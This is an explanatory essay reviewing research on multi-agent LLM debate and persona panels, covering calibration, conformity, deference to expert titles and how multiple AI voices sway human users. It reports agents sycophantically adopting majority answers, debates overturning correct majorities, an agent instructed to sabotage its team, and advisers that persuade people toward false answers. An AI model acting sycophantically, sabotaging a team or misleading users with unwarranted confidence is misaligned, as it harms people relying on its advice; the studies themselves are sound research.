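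On hard school maths, Ministral's agents finished the debate with an average confidence of 98.1 but got only 14.4% of their answers right. Agents that revised alone were almost as confident, at 97.9, and got 37.3% right. Debate lowered Ministral's accuracy, but it didn't create the high confidence. Most agents in the study had already reported a confidence of exactly 100 before any discussion.

Debate also made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how many points higher the agents' average confidence was when they were right than when they were wrong.

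| Model and questions | Revised alone | After debate | After reading about unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, maths | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, maths | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, academic questions | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, academic questions | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, academic questions | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The difference was smaller after debate in all six cases, but reading about unrelated problems reduced it by about as much. Any extra text from other agents may have had the same effect, so it isn't clear that the agents talked one another into false confidence.

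*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel that did have personas, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat. The panel judged whether a given text supported each of 1,950 claims from six datasets, half of which were supported. A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and whether the evidence covered the whole claim. Each agent gave a verdict before and after reading the others' arguments.

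An agent's confidence after the discussion correlated at 0.69 with its earlier confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether it was right. Discussion did make confidence a slightly better guide to which verdicts were right. The probability that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%, where 50% would be chance.

Even so, a user would have gained nothing by accepting only the panel's highest-confidence verdicts. Verdicts with a confidence of 60% to 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those with a confidence of at least 90% were right about 58% of the time.

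### Agreement can rise without accuracy

Bertalanič and Fortuna also varied how many other agents' output each Qwen agent could read. In this table, agreement is the average share of the ten agents that gave the most common answer on the academic questions, and accuracy refers to the final vote.

| Other agents each one could read | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (revised alone) | 81.7% | 66.7% |
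| Two | 81.6% | 60.7% |
| Four | 85.4% | 59.7% |
| Nine | 90.1% | 60.7% |

Increasing the number from two to nine made the agents agree more but did not make the team more accurate. A user who saw only the votes might take nine out of ten as better evidence than eight out of ten, even though the extra vote came from a change in the program.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the agreement to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with others. They report that Qwen's agents adopted the majority's previous answer 85.5% of the time on these questions. That figure probably overstates sycophancy, because agreement was already 87.2% before the discussion, so many of those agents must have held the majority's answer from the start.

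The maths results are better evidence of conformity. Agreement among Qwen's agents rose 25 points during debate, from 58.4% to 83.5%. It also rose to 73.0% when the agents revised their answers alone, so about 15 of those points might have come without any contact between agents. The other 10 are a more reasonable estimate of the effect of discussion.

Discussion doesn't always lead agents to agree. Ministral's agents agreed less after debating maths problems than after revising their answers alone, and the team's accuracy was 20.7% after debate, compared with 48.3% after revising alone. In 100 cases, the team was right after revising alone but wrong after debating. At least one agent had started the debate with the right answer in 96 of those cases, and in 56 the debate overturned a correct majority.

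In Ji's panel, the result depended partly on who spoke first. Panels that opened with the sceptic leaned towards rejecting claims, and those that opened with the advocate leaned towards accepting them. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, although the range was at most four points on the other five datasets. The typical second-round argument was also very close in meaning to one from the first round, so agents that changed their verdicts had usually seen little new.

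### How agents respond to an expert title

Personas in a panel may influence one another partly through their titles. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions, naming a person and the answer that person favoured, with no reasons given. The person's rank varied from student to senior professional. The researchers tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions in maths, law and medicine.

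One of the clearest results, shown in the table, comes from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly without a hint.

| Person named in the hint | Change in accuracy, wrong hint | Change in accuracy, right hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
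| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

A physician's wrong hint cut accuracy to 18.7%, and a right one raised it to 92.4%. The physician's wrong hint also made the model more confident overall, whereas the first-year student's made it less confident. The model did worse when a student gave the right answer than when it had no hint.

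Other models didn't always follow this pattern. On maths, Qwen-2.5-14B became 11 to 19 points more accurate after a wrong hint from any of the four people, which makes little sense as a response to advice. Mammen and colleagues measured the probability of each answer letter instead of letting the models write out a solution. The same shortcut may have distorted the PRISM study's results on expert labels. The general tendency to follow senior people is more convincing than any single number.

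Hiding the titles from the agents may not prevent this. Mammen and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between correct answers written in a professor's style and in a high-school student's style, with no titles attached. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity as it answered exam questions, the model became less likely to follow a physician's wrong hint. The model's response to titles therefore seems to overlap with its response to expert-sounding prose. A cardiologist agent is likely to write that way even if the other agents can't see its label.

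### Why teams don't simply follow their best member

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of models often do worse than their best member, even when that member is identified. If the models deferred to the expert, the team should do about as well as the expert alone. Each team had four different models, without personas, which held four rounds of open discussion and then a majority vote. Each team answered 100 questions from one of five benchmarks.

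According to the paper's abstract, teams lost up to 41.1% of their expert's performance, even when they knew who the expert was. The detailed results are less negative. The last column of this table shows how often at least one member had the right answer before the discussion.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
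| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% are for teams that had not been told who the expert was, measured against the scores in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the shortfall is (47.5 − 28.0)/47.5, or 41.1%. The "expert" could change with every question, so no single model achieved the scores in the last column.

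When the researchers named the expert, the teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers chose which member to name by using the answer key, which nobody has in ordinary use. A team that always copied the named member would have matched the last column. The teams fell short of it by 3.7% to 24.2%, which means they sometimes rejected a right answer that the researchers had pointed them to.

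The failure was larger when the task left room for compromise. In one exercise, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent received NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. Across all items, the informed agent's own ranking was off by a total of about 15 places. Its team's ranking was off by about 25, whether or not the others knew it was the expert. Those who knew had been told to adopt the expert's ranking and change it only for a clear reason.

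Pappu and colleagues then gave NASA's reasons to all four agents. The team was now off by only 16 places, so discussion did little harm when everyone had the same knowledge. The harm came when one informed agent had to work with three uninformed ones. The teams in this exercise consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two older and fairly weak models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

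One transcript shows how the expert's knowledge got lost. Other agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but suggested eighth place as a compromise. Teams that made more of these compromises tended to fall further short of their expert's performance (a correlation of 0.55). The gap tended to be smaller when the other members deferred to the expert more often (−0.44).

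#### How both findings can be true

An agent can give an expert too much weight when the expert is wrong and too little when the expert is right. Suppose an agent always moves 60% of the way toward an expert's ranking. If it first ranks an item fifth and the expert ranks it fifteenth, it moves the item to eleventh. That is four places off if the expert is right and six places off if the agent was right at first. The agent lacks a way to judge whether this expert is right about this particular item.

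The settings also differed. In *Who Endorsed It?*, the model received only the expert's opinion, and multiple-choice questions don't allow a compromise between answers. In the Moon exercise, three other agents kept talking, everything said stayed in the shared conversation, and the agents could always compromise by averaging their rankings. These differences may well let an expert dominate in the first setting but not in the second.

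Compromise keeps a group from fully following a good expert, but it also limits the harm a bad one can do. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly suffered.

On a typical persona panel, the "cardiologist" and the "economist" are the same model with the same knowledge, so deferring to one of them gains nothing unless it has its own documents or tools. However, neither study put expert titles into a discussion. A direct test would swap the titles while keeping every agent's answer and reasons the same, so that any change in the final vote would be due to the titles.

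In the invented discussion of the São Paulo job, the planner first advised against accepting and the coach advised in favour. The panel might finish with a unanimous "accept on conditions". That could be good advice, but the three agents wouldn't have reached it independently. It may only be the midpoint between the two opening opinions, in which case the unanimous vote adds no support.

### Training agents to state their confidence honestly

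If the main weakness is that confidence means so little, developers could try to make it more meaningful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that well-founded confidence would help a debate and trains agents to express it. The debates used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, without personas, and each agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10.

During training, an agent received a reward that depended on its confidence *c*, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward was

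ln(*c*) if the answer was right, and ln(1 − *c*) if it was wrong.

Both values are negative, so the best possible reward is close to zero. An agent that states 90% confidence loses about 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, it loses 0.98 on average. Stating 60% confidence would reduce its average loss to 0.67, the lowest it can achieve, so the reward favours confidence that matches accuracy over overconfidence.

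A second part of the reward was for giving the right answer after reading the other agents' answers and confidence levels, which was meant to teach agents when to follow someone else. For some debates, the program also generated ten starting answers and kept the five that differed most. The table averages the published scores for six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among independent answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
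| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Trained confidence and varied first answers | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate did worse than voting before training but slightly better afterward. Trained debate also beat voting on GPQA, a benchmark not used in training. Llama scored 29.0% there with a vote and 35.2% in debate with trained confidence, while Qwen improved only from 33.5% to 35.0%.

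Some of this gain is unrelated to confidence, because the trained agents had more practice than the agents in the vote, and a five-round debate uses far more computation than a vote among five answers. For a closer comparison, the researchers also trained agents to choose the best answer in a discussion without rewarding honest confidence. With varied first answers, those agents averaged 74.0% on Qwen and 70.0% on Llama, so the reward for honest confidence added about two points on Qwen and one on Llama.

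Just adding "state your confidence" to each persona's prompt is unlikely to give the same benefit, since Ji's agents did state their confidence and it revealed very little. It's also unknown whether agents trained this way would stay calibrated when told to act as world-class experts.

### What a user can infer from a unanimous or split vote

A second vote adds less when the personas often make the same mistakes. Ji measured the correlation between errors for each pair of personas on the panel.

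These figures allow a rough estimate of what agreement is worth. Suppose that two personas answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors have a correlation of *φ*. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

(*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*)) / (1 − 2(1 − *φ*)*p*(1 − *p*))

The next table assumes that each persona is right 80% of the time. The correlations are Ji's, except in the first row.

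| Pair | Correlation of errors | How often they agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent experts | 0 | 68% | 94% |
| Sceptic and advocate, on one set of Wikipedia claims | 0.288 | 77% | 89% |
| Sceptic and advocate, all six datasets | 0.516 | 85% | 85% |
| Sceptic and domain expert, all six datasets | 0.645 | 89% | 84% |
| Advocate and domain expert, all six datasets | 0.858 | 95% | 81% |

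When the domain expert agrees with the advocate, the chance of a right answer rises only from 80% to 81%. The sceptic's agreement raises it more, as one would expect from an agent whose job is to object. But the sceptic wasn't reliably different from the others. On claims that combined four separate statements, its errors had a correlation of 0.983 with the advocate's, so their votes there were almost the same.

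Better persona instructions may not solve this. Ji tested seven rewritten versions of the panel's prompts on 120 claims. For 49 of the claims, the original prompts and all seven rewrites failed. The best rewrite corrected seven verdicts, all by giving an answer where the original panel had abstained.

A unanimous panel shows mainly that the model gives the same answer under several instructions. This consistency is useful, because an answer that changed with every persona would be hard to trust. But a user should treat three matching answers from one model as only slightly better evidence than one, and shouldn't read the personas' stated confidence as a probability. Agreement means more if each persona answered without access to the others' answers, or if the personas used different models or documents.

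A split vote can be more informative than agreement. If the advocate and the domain expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and if they are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being the one. Such splits occur on only about one question in 20, but they are a strong reason to check before accepting either answer.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* provides some direct evidence for treating a split as a warning. Copies of one model gave more varied first answers on question sets that were harder for that model. This is another reason for a panel to show the user its first answers, since later discussion can hide the disagreement.

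The number of votes on each side is a poor guide to which side is right. If the advocate and the domain expert outvote the sceptic, their votes count for closer to one vote than two, because those personas nearly always make the same mistakes. The user would do better to look at what the disagreement is about. If the planner thinks the São Paulo contract lets the employer cancel the relocation stipend and the other two disagree, the user can read the clause. If all three accept the same facts and disagree only about whether the move is worth the risk, the user has to make that choice regardless of the vote.

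## Do people give several personas more weight than one assistant?

When three personas on one model agree, a user has little more evidence than a single answer would provide. People may still be more likely to go along with three voices than with one, and an expert title or a confident tone could add to the effect. Experiments on human participants show that extra voices can sway people, but they provide much less evidence about expert titles because most of the panels had none.

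### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested the number of voices while keeping the arguments the same. Their 94 participants discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. (The paper also gives the number as 93, but its statistical tests fit 94.)

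Each participant was randomly assigned to talk with one, three or five agents. The agents had first names, such as Bella and Cody, and cartoon faces, but no professions or other expert roles. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Their arguments came from a script, so participants heard the same points in the same order whether one agent made them all or several took turns. GPT-4 added only short replies, such as a follow-up question.

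Before and after the conversations, participants answered five questions about each topic on a six-point scale. When three agents disagreed with them, their opinions moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' side. When a single agent disagreed, their opinions moved an average of 0.16 points away from its side. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call a medium to large effect. The gap was about as large on the topic of video games, but the number of agents made no significant difference on the topic of self-driving cars.

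Participants also rated how much pressure they felt to agree. Five agents produced more pressure than one on both topics, again by about 0.7 standard deviations. The table shows some of the other results.

| Result | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who said they felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Participants who described some change of opinion when the agents disagreed with them | 18% | 29% | 37% |
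| Average move towards a more extreme opinion when the agents agreed with them, in points | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The percentages in the first row represent one, four and six people. In the last row, the results for five agents differed significantly from those for three, but neither differed significantly from the results for one agent. The study therefore doesn't show that a panel of supporters hardens people's opinions more than one supportive assistant does.

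Participants felt the most pressure from five agents, but three agents shifted opinions significantly more than one did and five did not. Song and colleagues suggest that participants resisted five agents because they felt pushed. That may be right, but the study didn't measure resistance directly, and with about 30 people per group, the difference between three agents and five could be due to chance.

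The groups also differed in more than the number of agents. The agents praised one another's points, and a host agent sometimes remarked that they all agreed. One participant said this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". A single agent can't create that impression, and a panel without such remarks might cause less pressure. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and its younger members tended to report more pressure, so age may explain part of the pressure reported in that group. Age can't explain the shift in opinion in the three-agent group, which was as old as the single-agent group.

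### Pressure or apparent evidence?

Psychologists distinguish two ways a group can persuade someone. Under normative influence, people go along with the group to fit in or avoid exclusion. Under informational influence, they take the group's agreement as evidence that a claim is true. In a panel, a gentler tone or an agent that takes the user's side might reduce normative influence. Informational influence is harder to fix because the user has misjudged how much evidence there is.

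Song and colleagues found that more agents raised ratings of normative influence but not informational influence. They suggest that people saw the agents as one system repeating itself.

The study's questionnaire isn't precise enough to establish this. One of its two statements about informational influence was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", which is also true of someone who gave in to pressure. The other was about being persuaded. Neither measured whether the agents' agreement made a claim seem more likely to be true. The topics also depend partly on values, so participants had less reason to treat agreement as evidence. The study shows that adding agents can matter even when the arguments stay the same, but not how much each route contributed.

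Apparent evidence seems to play a larger role in questions of fact. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed a factual statement and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

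On the factual statement, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, moving them 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than the gradual switch did. On values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. However, three opponents probably also made more counterarguments than one, a problem that Song and colleagues avoided with their script.

With the gradual switch, participants' confidence rose later and lasted, and by the end it was 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the group with a single opponent. Lee and Lee think that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even if nobody has added information. A persona panel that debates in front of the user and slowly converges could easily give the same impression. But some participants became suspicious when an agent changed sides without explaining why.

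In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used questions with known answers. Their 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and gave a final answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs called decision trees. Each was right in 70% of cases. GPT-4o put the advisers' reasons into words.

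People followed the majority more often when the advisers were unanimous. One participant wrote that the majority "seemed more correct". Average ratings of pressure stayed below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so few people seem to have felt pressured to agree. Contrary to Song and colleagues' findings, Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people can take agreement among AI advisers as evidence. Their questionnaire supports this only modestly, because people who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were followed it significantly more in only two of the six groups with several advisers.

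Research on other kinds of sources makes the conclusion more plausible. Four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Psychological Science) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports repeated one source as when the reports came from independent sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and uses a mathematical model, not tests on people, to work out the harm it causes. People would make the same mistake if they treated several personas on one model as separate opinions.

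Human-like features don't seem necessary for this and may not add to it. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers human names, photographs and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on how often people followed them or how accurate people's final answers were. Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people did not conform significantly to a group of robots in one repeat of a classic conformity experiment, but they did in another version.

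### A doctor's label on an AI answer

A photograph makes an adviser seem more human, but it isn't a claim of expertise. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the effect of a professional title in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3 answer medical questions from an online health service and asked four physicians to judge the answers' accuracy.

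In the labelling experiment, 100 people without medical expertise each rated ten answers, which were a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers. Each participant saw one randomly chosen label that attributed all the answers to a doctor, to AI or to a doctor assisted by AI.

People trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they had either of the other labels. The "Doctor" label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers. The labels generally made little difference to the other ratings, including how likely people were to follow the advice.

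This is somewhat reassuring about expert labels, because extra trust is a problem mainly when the advice is wrong. But each combination of label and answer type received only about 110 ratings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on inaccurate answers.

It also doesn't show that people noticed the errors. In a separate experiment without labels, participants called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the real doctors' answers. They were about as likely to say they would follow inaccurate AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as accurate AI advice (4.00). These participants were imagining they were patients, and people with a real illness might be more careful.

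The "Doctor" label also presented the answer as written by a human doctor. That is a stronger claim than "AI cardiologist", and California's AB 489 forbids AI systems to make claims of that kind. The useful test for persona panels would label the same answers "AI cardiologist" or "AI assistant", include some wrong answers, and have participants choose what to do. If the cardiologist label made people more likely to follow the right answers but not the wrong ones, the critics' objection would be much weaker.

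### How confident wording affects reliance

An agent without an expert title can still sound like an expert by using confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how people respond to such wording. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language.

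After each question, participants saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. This isolates the effect of the wording, because participants couldn't see the AI's answer to judge it. When the wording was highly confident, they relied on the AI about 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

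Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is…", than on openly confident ones. A persona therefore doesn't have to express confidence to be persuasive. Expressions of doubt reduced reliance, but less in Japanese than in English, so telling every persona to express its doubts won't protect all users equally.

The claim that people rely too much comes from multiplying two rates. On a separate set of exam questions in English, GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of the answers it worded with high confidence. People relied on such wording 66.3% of the time in English, which gives a 7.5% chance that someone relies on a wrong answer. The same calculation gives 55% for Llama 3.1 8B in Japanese.

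Participants never saw these wrong answers, so the calculation assumes that they would follow wrong answers as often as right ones. The word "overrely" is also doubtful for GPT-4o. If its confident answers are right 89% of the time, relying on two thirds of them could be too little, depending on how serious a mistake would be and how easy it is to look up the answer. For Llama in Japanese, where 70% of the confident answers were wrong, relying on 79% of them would clearly be too much.

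### When it is right to follow the panel

Defenders of panels can make the same point about the number of voices. If a panel is usually right, people benefit from being influenced by it. A patient who ignored MAI-DxO because they disliked being outvoted by its five doctors would probably be making a mistake. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people with three advisers predicted income correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Song and colleagues suggest using groups of agents to encourage healthier habits.

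Showing that people trust a panel more than a single assistant is therefore not enough, because the panel might deserve more trust. People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because AI was socially easier to consult.

A better measure is appropriate reliance, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The next table shows how often Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with a panel of three. The figures for wrong panels are calculated from the published rates at which people kept their own correct answers.

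| Prediction | Panel right, unanimous | Panel wrong, unanimous | Panel right, split | Panel wrong, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People were more likely to follow the panel when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they followed wrong unanimous panels slightly more often than right ones. The differences between right and wrong panels are uncertain because each person saw few cases in which a unanimous panel was wrong. The researchers also didn't assign unanimity at random, so unanimous and split cases may have differed in other ways.

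Whether unanimity helps depends on how often the panel is right when it disagrees with the user. Call that share *q*. If people follow a right panel with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, their final accuracy in these cases is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

Based on the income figures, if the panel is right in 80% of disagreements, people responding as they did to unanimous panels would be right 76% of the time, compared with 49% for people responding as they did to split panels. If the panel is right in 30% of disagreements, the order reverses, with 42% for the first group and 56% for the second.

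Responding strongly to unanimity served these participants fairly well because the advisers tended to be right when they all agreed. The argument that influence is a benefit works only if greater agreement goes with greater accuracy, and that link is weak among personas running on one model.

Appropriate reliance isn't a perfect measure either. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a user who can't check its answers is sensible to follow it, but the measure counts this as an error in the 5% of cases where the adviser is wrong. Researchers therefore need to compare how people treat good and bad advisers over many questions.

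In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared groups of participants who consulted a single language-model adviser. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with the adviser. Depending on the group, the adviser had been right every time, half the time or never.

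When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of telling good advisers from bad ones. This is a serious problem for panels because people often want advice from them that can't be checked soon, if at all. Someone who takes the job in São Paulo may wait a year to find out whether the planner was right, and may never know what would have happened if they had refused.

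A good record can lead users to trust an adviser when it is wrong. In the experiment with feedback, some participants had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a false answer. It moved their confidence towards that answer by about 46 points, about as much as helpful advisers did across true and false answers combined. A user who has got good advice about savings from a "financial planner" could accept its mistakes about Brazilian tax just as readily.

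### Would it help to say that one model wrote everything?

The obvious remedy is a notice such as "One AI model wrote all three answers, so their agreement is not independent evidence." No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding such a notice to a persona panel makes people less likely to follow the panel's advice. Lee and Lee propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, but they haven't tested the idea.

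Telling people that the agents are AI is not enough, since Song and colleagues' participants already knew that. It may still help a little. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people resisted adopting wording from partners they thought were AI, but the pressure to conform grew with the share of agents in the group and worked against that resistance.

The most relevant evidence on disclosure comes from research on human sources. The University of New South Wales article *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a follow-up to the consensus experiments. Participants became better at identifying a true consensus when they learned where the information came from and how the original sources had reached their conclusions.

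That gives some hope for panels whose members use different models or documents, because the developer can explain what makes them independent. When all the members run on one model, the developer has no such independence to explain. A notice would instead have to get people to discount agreement they have just read, and the follow-up study doesn't show that this is possible.

A notice could also make users too distrustful. Some of Lee and Lee's participants concluded that repetitive or scripted agents were putting coordinated pressure on them, and held more firmly to their original opinion. A user who dismissed the whole São Paulo panel for that reason might also dismiss a sound warning about the savings.

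A fair test would give people the same arguments from one assistant, from three expert personas, or from three expert personas with the notice. Some of the advice would be wrong. The notice would succeed if it made people follow wrong advice less often without a similar drop for correct advice.

The notice would probably also have to explain how sharing a model affects the vote, because few people could work it out. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. When the simulated errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 66. The user would see the same unanimous vote in both cases.
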